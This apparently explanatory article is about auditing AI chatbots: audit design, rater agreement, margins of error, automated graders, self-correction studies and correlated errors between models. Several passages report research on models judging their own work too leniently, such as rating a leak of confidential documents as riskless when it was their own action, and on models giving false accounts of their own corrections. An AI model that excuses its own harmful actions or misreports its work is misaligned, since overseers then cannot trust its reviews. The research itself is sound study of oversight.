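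Asking every day exposed errors that a single round would probably have missed. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives several examples. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, various models gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. On 4 August, Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. The fact-checkers worked out that it had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, which left the arrivals of 1 August in the result.

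### Questions chosen to be hard

Tiller and colleagues wrote their health questions to resemble common searches, but also to "strain" the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The 49.6% figure therefore applies to 50 difficult questions and isn't an estimate for the health questions people usually ask. Full Fact's August trial has a similar limit because it concentrated on fakes and false claims.

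The EBU and BBC reply that they did not try to trick the assistants. They started with popular searches and kept the questions that the most broadcasters had covered, so good sources existed and the questions were probably easier. But they also began each prompt with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would write. In 54% of its answers, Gemini claimed to draw on a source but linked to a different one or didn't link to it at all. The EBU and BBC think the added instruction may be the reason. If they are right, Gemini's sourcing score is a poor guide to how it cites sources when users ask a question without such an instruction.

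None of these three audits sampled people's real conversations with chatbots. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* (Luo, Cao and Ding, 2026) came a little closer by submitting 15 terms from Google Trends unchanged, but a search term leaves out the personal details and follow-up questions that someone might add in a conversation.

Auditors who choose hard questions can reply that they are looking for weaknesses, and that they would need far more answers to find them with easy questions. Chatbots can also score well on hard questions. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports a test that NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard built from false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI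 summaries above search results did worse.

### Raters who disagree

Two raters can agree on most answers partly by luck. Suppose two doctors each judge 20 of 100 answers unsafe, and 12 answers are on both lists. They also agree that 72 answers are safe, so they agree on 84 in all. If each had picked 20 answers at random, they would still have agreed on 68 on average, because 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

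$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5.$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. These doctors agree on 84% of answers, but they agree on only 12 of the 28 answers that at least one of them called unsafe.

Raters can agree much more when the criteria are fixed in advance. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five reviewers independently rated 300 answers about nerve pain in diabetes. Their agreement on safety, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.874.

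In the EBU and BBC study, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across 23 sets of ratings (one broadcaster rated answers in two languages). Each set had about 120 answers, so chance would rarely have moved a result more than about 9 points from the overall 45%. Some of the remaining variation may come from real differences between languages, or from how much each broadcaster had published online. The EBU and BBC also acknowledge that raters probably applied the scale differently.

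They had tried to prevent this with written and video briefings and examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. Afterwards, project teams checked that every significant issue was supported by evidence and classified correctly. This check can remove false alarms but is much less likely to find errors that the journalist missed.

Agreement between raters doesn't prove accuracy, since two raters who share an outdated belief will agree with each other. Huang and colleagues found that experts can be wrong even within their own fields. Publishing the ratings with reasons lets other experts challenge such mistakes.

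### Broadcasters judging the use of their own work

The journalists in the EBU and BBC study had no stake in the assistants' success, but their employers may have had an interest in seeing the assistants fail. The report's foreword warns that assistants may divert readers from publishers, and calls for more control over how AI companies use publishers' content. Removing the assistants' names prevents journalists from favouring one assistant over another, but they could still judge all four too harshly.

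The auditors have several good replies. A broadcaster's staff know its articles well, so they can tell when an assistant has misrepresented one. The criteria did not penalise an assistant for using other sources. Outsiders can easily confirm many of the errors, such as naming the wrong pope. Hurt feelings were most likely to affect judgments about whether an assistant had attributed opinions to the broadcaster, but the auditors found significant issues of this kind in only 6% of the answers that used its content. Accuracy problems were more than three times as common.

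Borderline ratings are harder to defend. When ChatGPT described some climate measures as "positive steps", the Dutch broadcaster NOS/NPO objected that readers might attribute this value judgment to the broadcaster. A rater from another field might not have objected.

Other auditors can have a similar interest. The British consumer organisation Which? scored five AI tools on 15 common money questions in *Can AI answer your money questions?*, and their overall scores ranged from 60% to 68%. Which? also sells money guidance by subscription. That is a reason to publish the tools' answers alongside the scores, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

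Auditors can also recruit raters from outside. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics*, the Media and Journalism Research Center had experts rate how eight chatbots described sensitive topics in 15 countries. The BBC's first study of assistants, Elliott's *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), suggested that a regulator or research institute might be best placed to run regular evaluations. Such an auditor would have less of a stake in the result than the BBC, though who appoints and pays it would still matter.

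### Results that age quickly

Developers replace models faster than people can audit them. When the EBU and BBC collected their answers, the free version of ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. By 16 October 2025, days before the report came out, free ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5. The health audit took 14 months from questions to publication. By 1 July 2026, when Luo and colleagues ran their test, ChatGPT displayed the name GPT-5.5 and Gemini displayed 3.5 Flash. The percentages for these two services in both older audits therefore describe models their developers have since replaced.

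The BBC can compare two rounds of its own ratings, in which the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the middle of 2025. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which probably made the improvement look smaller. But the second round was less likely to include fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly, so some of the improvement may come from easier questions.

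A newer paper, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, tested chatbot answers about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. Four of those eight came from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, with none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity.

Newer models can still make the same kinds of error as older ones, though. In 2025, ChatGPT still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor in a response to the broadcaster DW. According to TRT Haber, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as British prime minister on 15 September 2026, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

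The obvious remedy is to repeat the audits. In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU released its results and said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Full Fact published its first assessment within weeks of the last answers it covers, and plans to publish more over the coming year.

### How much a sample can establish

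If auditors rate *n* independently chosen answers and find that a share *p* is wrong, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The 95% margin of error is 6.2 percentage points either way for the health audit's 49.6% of 250 answers, and 1.9 points for the EBU and BBC's 45% of 2,709 answers. A small sample can make a model look more accurate than it is, as may have happened in the wrist-injury test. That test included only 11 answers from ChatGPT 5.5, and a model that makes a mistake in 20% of its answers would still get 11 in a row right about one time in 12.

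The formula treats each answer as separate evidence, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. In the EBU and BBC study, 47% of answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could have changed the overall result, no matter how many answers to each question the journalists had rated.

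Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which is the factor by which such clustering increases the variance:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Here *m* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same question. If the answers are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and clustering makes no difference. If they are always right or wrong together, *ρ* is 1 and 90 answers to one question give no more information than one answer.

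The EBU and BBC had about 90 answers per question, and the variation between questions suggests a *ρ* of around 0.05. That gives a design effect of about 5.5, so the 2,709 answers carry roughly as much information about news questions in general as 500 independent ones. The margin of error widens from 1.9 points to 4.4. The health audit had only five answers per question, so the same *ρ* would widen its margin from 6.2 points to 6.8. The EBU and BBC answers are also clustered by broadcaster.

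Auditors who want a more precise overall rate should therefore usually add new questions before collecting more answers to the same ones. Full Fact's daily prompts to five chatbots would produce about 7,700 answers to only 22 questions in ten weeks. This design is good for finding out whether a chatbot keeps changing its answer, but much weaker for estimating how often chatbots are wrong about British public life.

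### Correcting an automated auditor with human labels

The EBU and BBC say their method still depends too heavily on journalists to serve as a large, regular benchmark. A model auditor can check far more answers. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a May 2026 study in which the start-up Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and had its own AI model grade the answers. The model flagged at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. To interpret this figure, readers need to know how often the model catches real errors and how often it flags correct answers as wrong. People can measure both rates by labelling a sample of the same answers.

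Let *p* be the true share of wrong answers, *s* the auditor's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. The auditor flags a share *s* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the correct ones, so the share of all answers that it flags is

$$q = sp + f(1-p).$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose an auditor flags 18% of answers, detects 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. The true error rate is then (0.18 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or 20%. In 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong, and the auditor flags 140 of them along with 40 of the 800 correct ones. The total of 180 flags is 20 below the true number of errors because the 60 missed errors outnumber the 40 false alarms.

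With the same detection and false-alarm rates, Forum AI's 36% would mean that about 48% of the election answers contained an error. If its grader detected 90% of errors and wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers, the true figure would be about 23%. Both pairs of rates are invented, but they show how far a reported percentage can be from the real one. An Anthropic spokesperson responded to the study by asking to review the underlying data, and a public sample would let anyone do so.

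The correction depends on accurate estimates of *s* and *f*. Suppose experts label 300 random answers and find 60 wrong and 240 correct, and the auditor had flagged 42 of the wrong answers and 12 of the correct ones. These results give the rates of 70% and 5% used above. But with only 60 wrong answers in the sample, the real detection rate could easily be 60% or 80%, which would put the corrected error rate at 24% or 17%. If the experts themselves miss errors, their mistakes will carry over into the corrected rate.

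The experts' labels already show that 60 of 300 answers are wrong, so the formula adds little for that batch. It is more useful for later, unlabelled batches, as long as the auditor's rates stay the same. Those rates could change if a new chatbot made subtler errors, or if the auditor's threshold shifted, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri found after an earlier repair. If the false-alarm rate rose unnoticed from 5% to 8% and the auditor still flagged 18% of answers, the formula would give an error rate of 20% when the true rate was 16%. Experts therefore need to label some new answers in each round, including ones that the auditor passed.

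## Whether a model can audit its own output

Expert labels take time and money, and the reader with the vaccine paragraph has no experts to ask. But she can type "check your references" in the same conversation with the model that wrote the paragraph. Her request, including the limit to the past five years, is still there, so she doesn't have to explain the task again. The second pass takes little computation, partly because the provider can reuse work already done on the conversation.

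There is also some reason to expect a second pass to find errors, because a model may get a fact wrong in a long answer and still get it right when asked about that fact alone. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked Meta's Llama 65B for lists, such as politicians born in Boston. About 17% of the names it listed were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of separate questions about individual names.

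Researchers call a model's review of its own output "intrinsic self-correction" when the model gets no new evidence, such as search results, test results or a hint that its answer is wrong.

### Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts to have the same model write, critique and revise a draft. The first prompt requests the draft. The second includes the draft and requests feedback that identifies specific passages and proposes changes. The third requests a new draft based on that feedback. The second and third prompts repeat, with earlier drafts and feedback included, until the model finds nothing more to change or has revised four times. In one example, the draft was a program that added the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. In its feedback, the model described this as slow and suggested the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which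 the next draft used.

The results depended on the task. For conversational replies, a GPT-4 judge preferred GPT-4's revised version to its first draft 74.6% of the time. On grade-school maths, scored against an answer key, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths solutions was "everything looks good". Gains in maths exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers, so the models could often fix an error once it was pointed out.

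Chain-of-Verification replaces open-ended feedback with questions. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the draft's facts, answers them, and rewrites the draft using the answers. In one example, a draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. The model wrote questions about where each was born, answered Chicago and Boston, and dropped both names.

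A model that can see its draft while answering questions meant to check it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore tried asking each question in a separate prompt without the draft. They tested this on short biographies and scored the results with an automated version of FActScore, which measures the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Llama 65B's score rose from 55.9% to 60.8% when it wrote and answered the questions in one prompt, and to 63.7% when it answered them separately. Adding a step that explicitly compared each answer with the draft raised the score to 71.4%.

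The biographies also got shorter, from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. Multiplying by the scores gives about 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts per biography before the review, and about 8.8 and 3.5 after it. The review removed about half of the unsupported facts and few of the supported ones. It did less well on the lists of people, where the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining names were wrong.

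Open questions worked slightly better than yes/no questions, perhaps because models tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. The reader checking the vaccine claim would probably do better to ask "What efficacy did the trial report?" than "Is 91% right?"

When a model checks its own draft, its answers come from the same memory as the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Verification may confirm a wrong answer if the model has no outside data. In a biography test, PerplexityAI, which searched the web, still did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts.

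### The objection from 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. (This Huang is not the lead author of *DeepFact*.) They found that some of the reported gains from self-correction came from experiments that used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. This kept the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so revision could not lower its score.

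Self-correction with the answer key raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. On grade-school maths, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The GPT-4 figures come from 200 problems, so the total drop is 13 correct answers. None of three wordings of the review request raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy, though the gentlest lowered its maths score by only one problem in 200.

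Even a successful correction could come with a false explanation. On the gift-bag problem from Khan's test, GPT-3.5 first answered $18, the same mistake GPT-4o made. When it reviewed its work, it reached the right answer, $24, but wrongly attributed its error to the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which the problem supplies.

Huang and colleagues also argued that some self-review only makes up for a poor first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt lacked a clear instruction to use all of them. Self-review raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. When they added the instruction to the first prompt, a later version of the model covered 81.8% in its first draft, and self-review lowered that to 75.1%.

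"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also criticises a second pass for using computation that could go to something else. In one of its experiments, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems with one another, which took nine responses per problem and gave 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

### Wrong answers repaired and right answers spoiled

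These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and two studies from 2026 tested newer ones. Both studies counted how often a second pass corrected a wrong answer and how often it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with publicly available weights on grade-school maths, yes/no questions about a passage, and questions about whether correlations support a causal claim. Reconsidering lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 cases on maths, 20 of 28 on the yes/no questions and 9 of 26 on causation. The totals hide a lot of movement in both directions:

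| Model | Task | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 230 of 1,319 | 381 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Maths | 1,049 of 1,319 | 130 | 44 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Maths | 1,220 of 1,319 | 27 | 31 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Yes/no | 2,807 of 3,270 | 96 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes/no | 2,921 of 3,270 | 122 | 159 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Causation | 1,496 of 2,246 | 301 | 50 |

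The net effect depends on how good the first answers were. If a share *a* of them is right, and the review repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *h* of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

When Llama-3.1-70B reviewed its own answers, it repaired 35% of the wrong ones and spoiled only 5.4% of the right ones, but its accuracy fell because it had many more right answers to spoil. Review raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below *r*/(*r* + *h*), where *r* is the share of wrong answers it repairs and *h* is the share of right answers it spoils. For Llama-3.1-70B that threshold was about 87%, and it started at 89%. At the same repair rate, a more accurate model has to spoil a smaller share of its right answers to benefit from review. A model that started at 99% would have to spoil fewer than about one in 280.

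The largest gain in the table is probably weak evidence about checking. Llama-3.1-8B got only 17% of the maths problems right at first, whereas the much older Llama 2 70B got 62% on a sample of the same problems in 2023. Something in the test's set-up probably lowered Llama-3.1-8B's first score.

A self-review can also leave accuracy unchanged. In Zhang's maths test, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before the review and the same 533 after it. The review explicitly kept 869 answers, at least 336 of which must have been wrong. For another 432, the review contained no clear verdict and the software kept the original.

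Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found larger and more consistent gains from self-correction on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. One such task was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a whole formula comes out true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong answer on 17.9% of all puzzles and never spoiled a right one, while Mistral Large corrected a wrong answer on 32.5% and spoiled a right one on 2.1%.

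On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a reasoning benchmark, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5% after review. But it kept fewer than a quarter of its original right answers, and the rest of its right answers after review came from changing wrong ones. This looks more like guessing again than checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 73% of its right answers on these questions, and its accuracy rose by only 1.2 points.

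Stav and colleagues compared two or three passes with one, but didn't test whether a majority vote would have used the extra computation better. Self-review did best on the SAT task, but a short program could check those solutions with certainty, so an auditor wouldn't need a model for them.

The unqualified claim in the 2023 paper's title no longer holds, because several newer models improve some of their reasoning without outside help. But the paper's explanation, that models often can't tell whether their reasoning is right, still fits most of the losses. Neither 2026 study included that year's strongest commercial models, which might do better.

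### Training a model to judge its own answers

If judging is the weak step, developers could train models to do it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tried this on three small Qwen2.5 models. Each model wrote several solutions to a maths problem, and a program labelled each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with a reference answer. The model then received a problem and one of its own solutions to it, had to judge whether the solution was right, and earned a reward when its verdict matched the label. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't score well by approving everything.

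After training, the researchers had the models judge solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before training, after ordinary training to solve problems, and after training to judge:

| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
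| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to judge helped all three models. They also solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, with much shorter reasoning. This is the best evidence here that models can learn to review their own output, but the advantage over ordinary training nearly vanished for the largest model, and its verdicts were still wrong about 30% of the time.

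Chen and colleagues also discarded every training problem for which all of a model's solutions were wrong, because they considered such problems too hard for it. The model therefore got no practice on the mistakes it always makes, which matter most to an auditor. The method also needs a reference answer for every problem, which exists for maths exercises but not for most research reports.

OpenAI has trained models to confess their own failures, a skill related to self-auditing. A confession could give an auditor a lead, but the auditor would still have to compare it with an independent record of what the model did, because a report of no failures looks the same whether the model behaved well or missed its own mistake.

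### Leniency towards its own work

A model may also judge its own work too kindly. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by changing where the same piece of work appeared in a conversation. In the baseline, the work appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied. In the other conditions, either the work appeared as the model's own earlier reply, followed by a request to rate it, or the model wrote and rated it in a single reply.

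The researchers report testing ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated fixes for real software bugs, as well as code that had become insecure because the researchers had planted bad advice in the files. They also rated the risk of computer actions, such as opening a phishing link or forwarding confidential documents. Simpler tests used ethical dilemmas and multiple-choice questions.

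The bug fixes show most clearly how much less accurate the ratings become, because running the software's tests reveals which fixes worked. Khullar and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing scores 0.5. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when the fix appeared as the model's earlier reply, and 0.89 when the model rated the fix in the same reply that contained it. Leniency raised the ratings of faulty fixes more than those of working ones.

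This differs from the leniency that Mazaheri and Mazaheri found after an earlier audit and repair, which was mostly a shift in the threshold for flagging. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a lower value means the model became worse at telling good work from bad, and a stricter instruction would not fully restore its performance.

In one of the security tests, the model was five times as likely to approve an insecure change when the change appeared as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts that large in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

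The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the work. When the researchers replaced the earlier reply with another model's bug fix, the rating usually changed little, and AUROC stayed at 0.99. Telling a model that it had written something also had little effect, typically less than half a point out of 10. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own output, but they don't establish how. Whatever led a model to choose an approach may also lead it to rate that approach highly, though the researchers didn't test this.

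The phishing and scam scenarios were exceptions. They were all written in advance, but some models still rated the actions as less risky when the actions appeared to be their own.

A developer who tests a self-reviewing system on a fixed set of examples may therefore get a misleadingly good result, because the system will not have written most of them. The same caution applies to the table of trained judges above, which shows how well they assess DeepSeek's solutions rather than their own. Asking for the review in a new conversation avoids most of this leniency, although the same model is still doing the review.

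### What a private correction tells an outsider

A model can catch some errors in its own draft before an outside audit. It can check the draft against requirements it has been given, such as a list of points to cover or a formula to satisfy, and can remove claims that it contradicts when asked about them separately. The auditor may then have fewer errors to find.

A completed self-review is weak evidence that an answer is right. In the Self-Refine test, ChatGPT got about 25% of the maths problems wrong but approved 94% of its solutions. Even if every solution it criticised was wrong, about 20% of those it approved were wrong too, so its approval lowered the chance of an error by only about five percentage points at best.

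Providers could make self-review more informative by publishing its detection and false-alarm rates. They would have to measure those rates on the model's own fresh output, in the kind of conversations customers have with it. Outsiders would also need to know that the review had run.

Showing the review to the user helps in a different way, because a list of verification questions tells her which facts the model considered, and she can look up the answers herself. The model's own answers don't prove that those facts are right, and its account of what it corrected may be wrong, as it was with the gift bags. If the model replaces the link to the eye study with one to the vaccine trial, its paragraph is better, but the user has to open the new link to know that.

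## Whether a different model makes different mistakes

A reader who doesn't trust a model's check of its own paragraph can paste the paragraph into another company's chatbot. If the second model also gives efficacy as about 91%, she'll probably feel more confident. How much more confident she should be depends on whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose an auditor answers a multiple-choice question without seeing the generator's answer, and flags that answer if the two differ. A wrong answer then passes only if the auditor picks the same wrong option. If each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the auditor gets 20% of questions wrong, with errors that are unrelated to the generator's and spread randomly among the wrong options, then 0.2 × 1/3, or about 7%, of the generator's errors pass. If the same questions are hard for both models, the auditor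 might err on half the questions that the generator gets wrong, and pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. Then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the generator's errors pass.

When two models' errors are correlated, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the same invented example, suppose the generator also gets 20% of questions wrong. If the errors are unrelated, both models are right on 64% of questions and share a wrong answer on 1.3%, so an answer they agree on has a 2% chance of being wrong. With the correlated errors, and the auditor still wrong on 20% of questions overall, both are right on 70% and share a wrong answer on 6%, which raises that chance to about 8%.

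### How often models share a wrong answer

The 60% in that example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

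Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models. On Helm, agreement on errors was about 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, and 2 points higher when both models had the same developer. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

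The comparison with random picking probably overstates how alike the models are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make every good model appear to make the same mistake. Accurate models also err mainly on the hardest questions, which may be the ones with the most tempting wrong options. These explanations don't help an auditor much, because a checking model that shares an error will miss it whatever the cause.

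Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared errors as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

Difficulty alone can make two models fail together. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, therefore tested whether 18 models shared more failures than difficulty would explain. For each pair of models *i* and *j*, they took the failure rate $d_t$ of the other 16 models as the difficulty of question *t*, and estimated each model's probability *p* of failing at that difficulty. With *Y* equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, their index over *T* questions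 is

$$\mathrm{BEI}_w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-d_t)^w\,(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t}).$$

If two models each fail an easy question 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they should both fail it only 1% of the time, so a joint failure raises the index. The exponent *w* gives easy questions more weight. A second index measures how often two models choose the same wrong option, after adjusting for how often other models chose it. Kuai and colleagues found significant dependence within and across model families, including among recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

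They then had three of the models judge answers to new questions. The more a judge depended on another model by these indices, the more often the answers it approved from that model were wrong. The rank correlations were 0.51 and 0.52 on law and business questions, and 0.44 and 0.46 on maths problems. The first index's results are sensitive to the choice of *w*. On the maths problems, its correlation was 0.44 with *w* = 1 but 0.03 with *w* = 0 and 0.28 with *w* = 2. The second index doesn't use *w*, and it is better evidence that dependence leads judges to approve too many answers.

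### Whether judges prefer their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones by other models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models recognise and favour their own text, and Kim and colleagues note that many researchers use a separate model as judge to avoid this. (The leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured is a narrower effect, which depends on the work appearing as the model's own action in the conversation.)

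Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave its own outputs an average score of 5.78 and other models' outputs 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and the others 4.35. GPT-5.5 may have written better answers than the other models and Grok 4.3 worse ones, and the paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls.

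*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer comparison, between how often a judge favours its own wrong answer and how often it favours a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) estimated a self-preference bias close to zero for DeepSeek-V3 and a clearly negative one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which favoured other models' outputs over its own. The claim that models generally favour their own outputs therefore seems too strong.

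Where a model favours its own outputs when auditing, switching to another company's model may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behaved like them, as well as their own outputs.

### Checking answers across model families

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of self-checking with outside checking. They tested 37 models on nine sets of questions, with each model judging its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. They measured gain, the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

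Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and an auditor approves 90% of its right answers. If the auditor also approves 80% of the wrong ones, 63% of the approved answers are right, a gain of 3 points. If it approves only 40% of the wrong ones, the gain is 17 points.

Gains were smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked other families. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker approved. Self-checking added little for newer models, and Lu and colleagues suggest this is partly because they already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, but in only 1–2% of those by the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

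Gains were also larger on maths and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. Checking the vaccine figure requires factual knowledge, so a second model without access to the trial report might not help much.

However, these averages also reflect differences in how hard the errors are to catch. A strong model checking itself has to catch a strong model's errors, but when it checks other families, many of the answers come from small, weak models. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests the checking of hard maths, found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught Claude's errors most easily, and that Claude was the weakest checker of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini both did worst on Gemini's errors, so Gemini's poor result there may reflect the difficulty of those errors rather than a blind spot for its own work.

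### Song's experiment with planted errors

Song studied reviews of longer work. Besides context and model independence, Song's scheme includes temporal independence, meaning the reviewer hasn't reviewed the same work before, and structural independence, meaning the reviewer isn't subordinate to the generator. Only some of the reviewers saw the original request.

According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each item contained five planted errors of different types, 150 in total. Song compared ten ways of reviewing the items and used each way three times per item, for a total of 900 sessions. Four of the ten used Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

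In single reviews, using a different model did not clearly improve results. GPT-5.4's best F1 was 32.3%, against 28.6% for the original model in a fresh session, and the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% when it saw the request and 27.0% when it didn't, no better than the 27.1% for the original model reviewing in its original session. Only a second review in the same conversation, at 21.7%, differed significantly from the fresh-session review.

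Pairs of reviews gave the more interesting result:

| Reviews combined | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two by the same model in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by the same model, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4, on 29 items | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One of each, on the same 29 items | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair's lead of 14 points over two same-model reviews is significant (*p* = 0.006), but its lead of about 4 points over two GPT-5.4 reviews is not (*p* = 0.184). GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer, because it was a different model, or both. Song says the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

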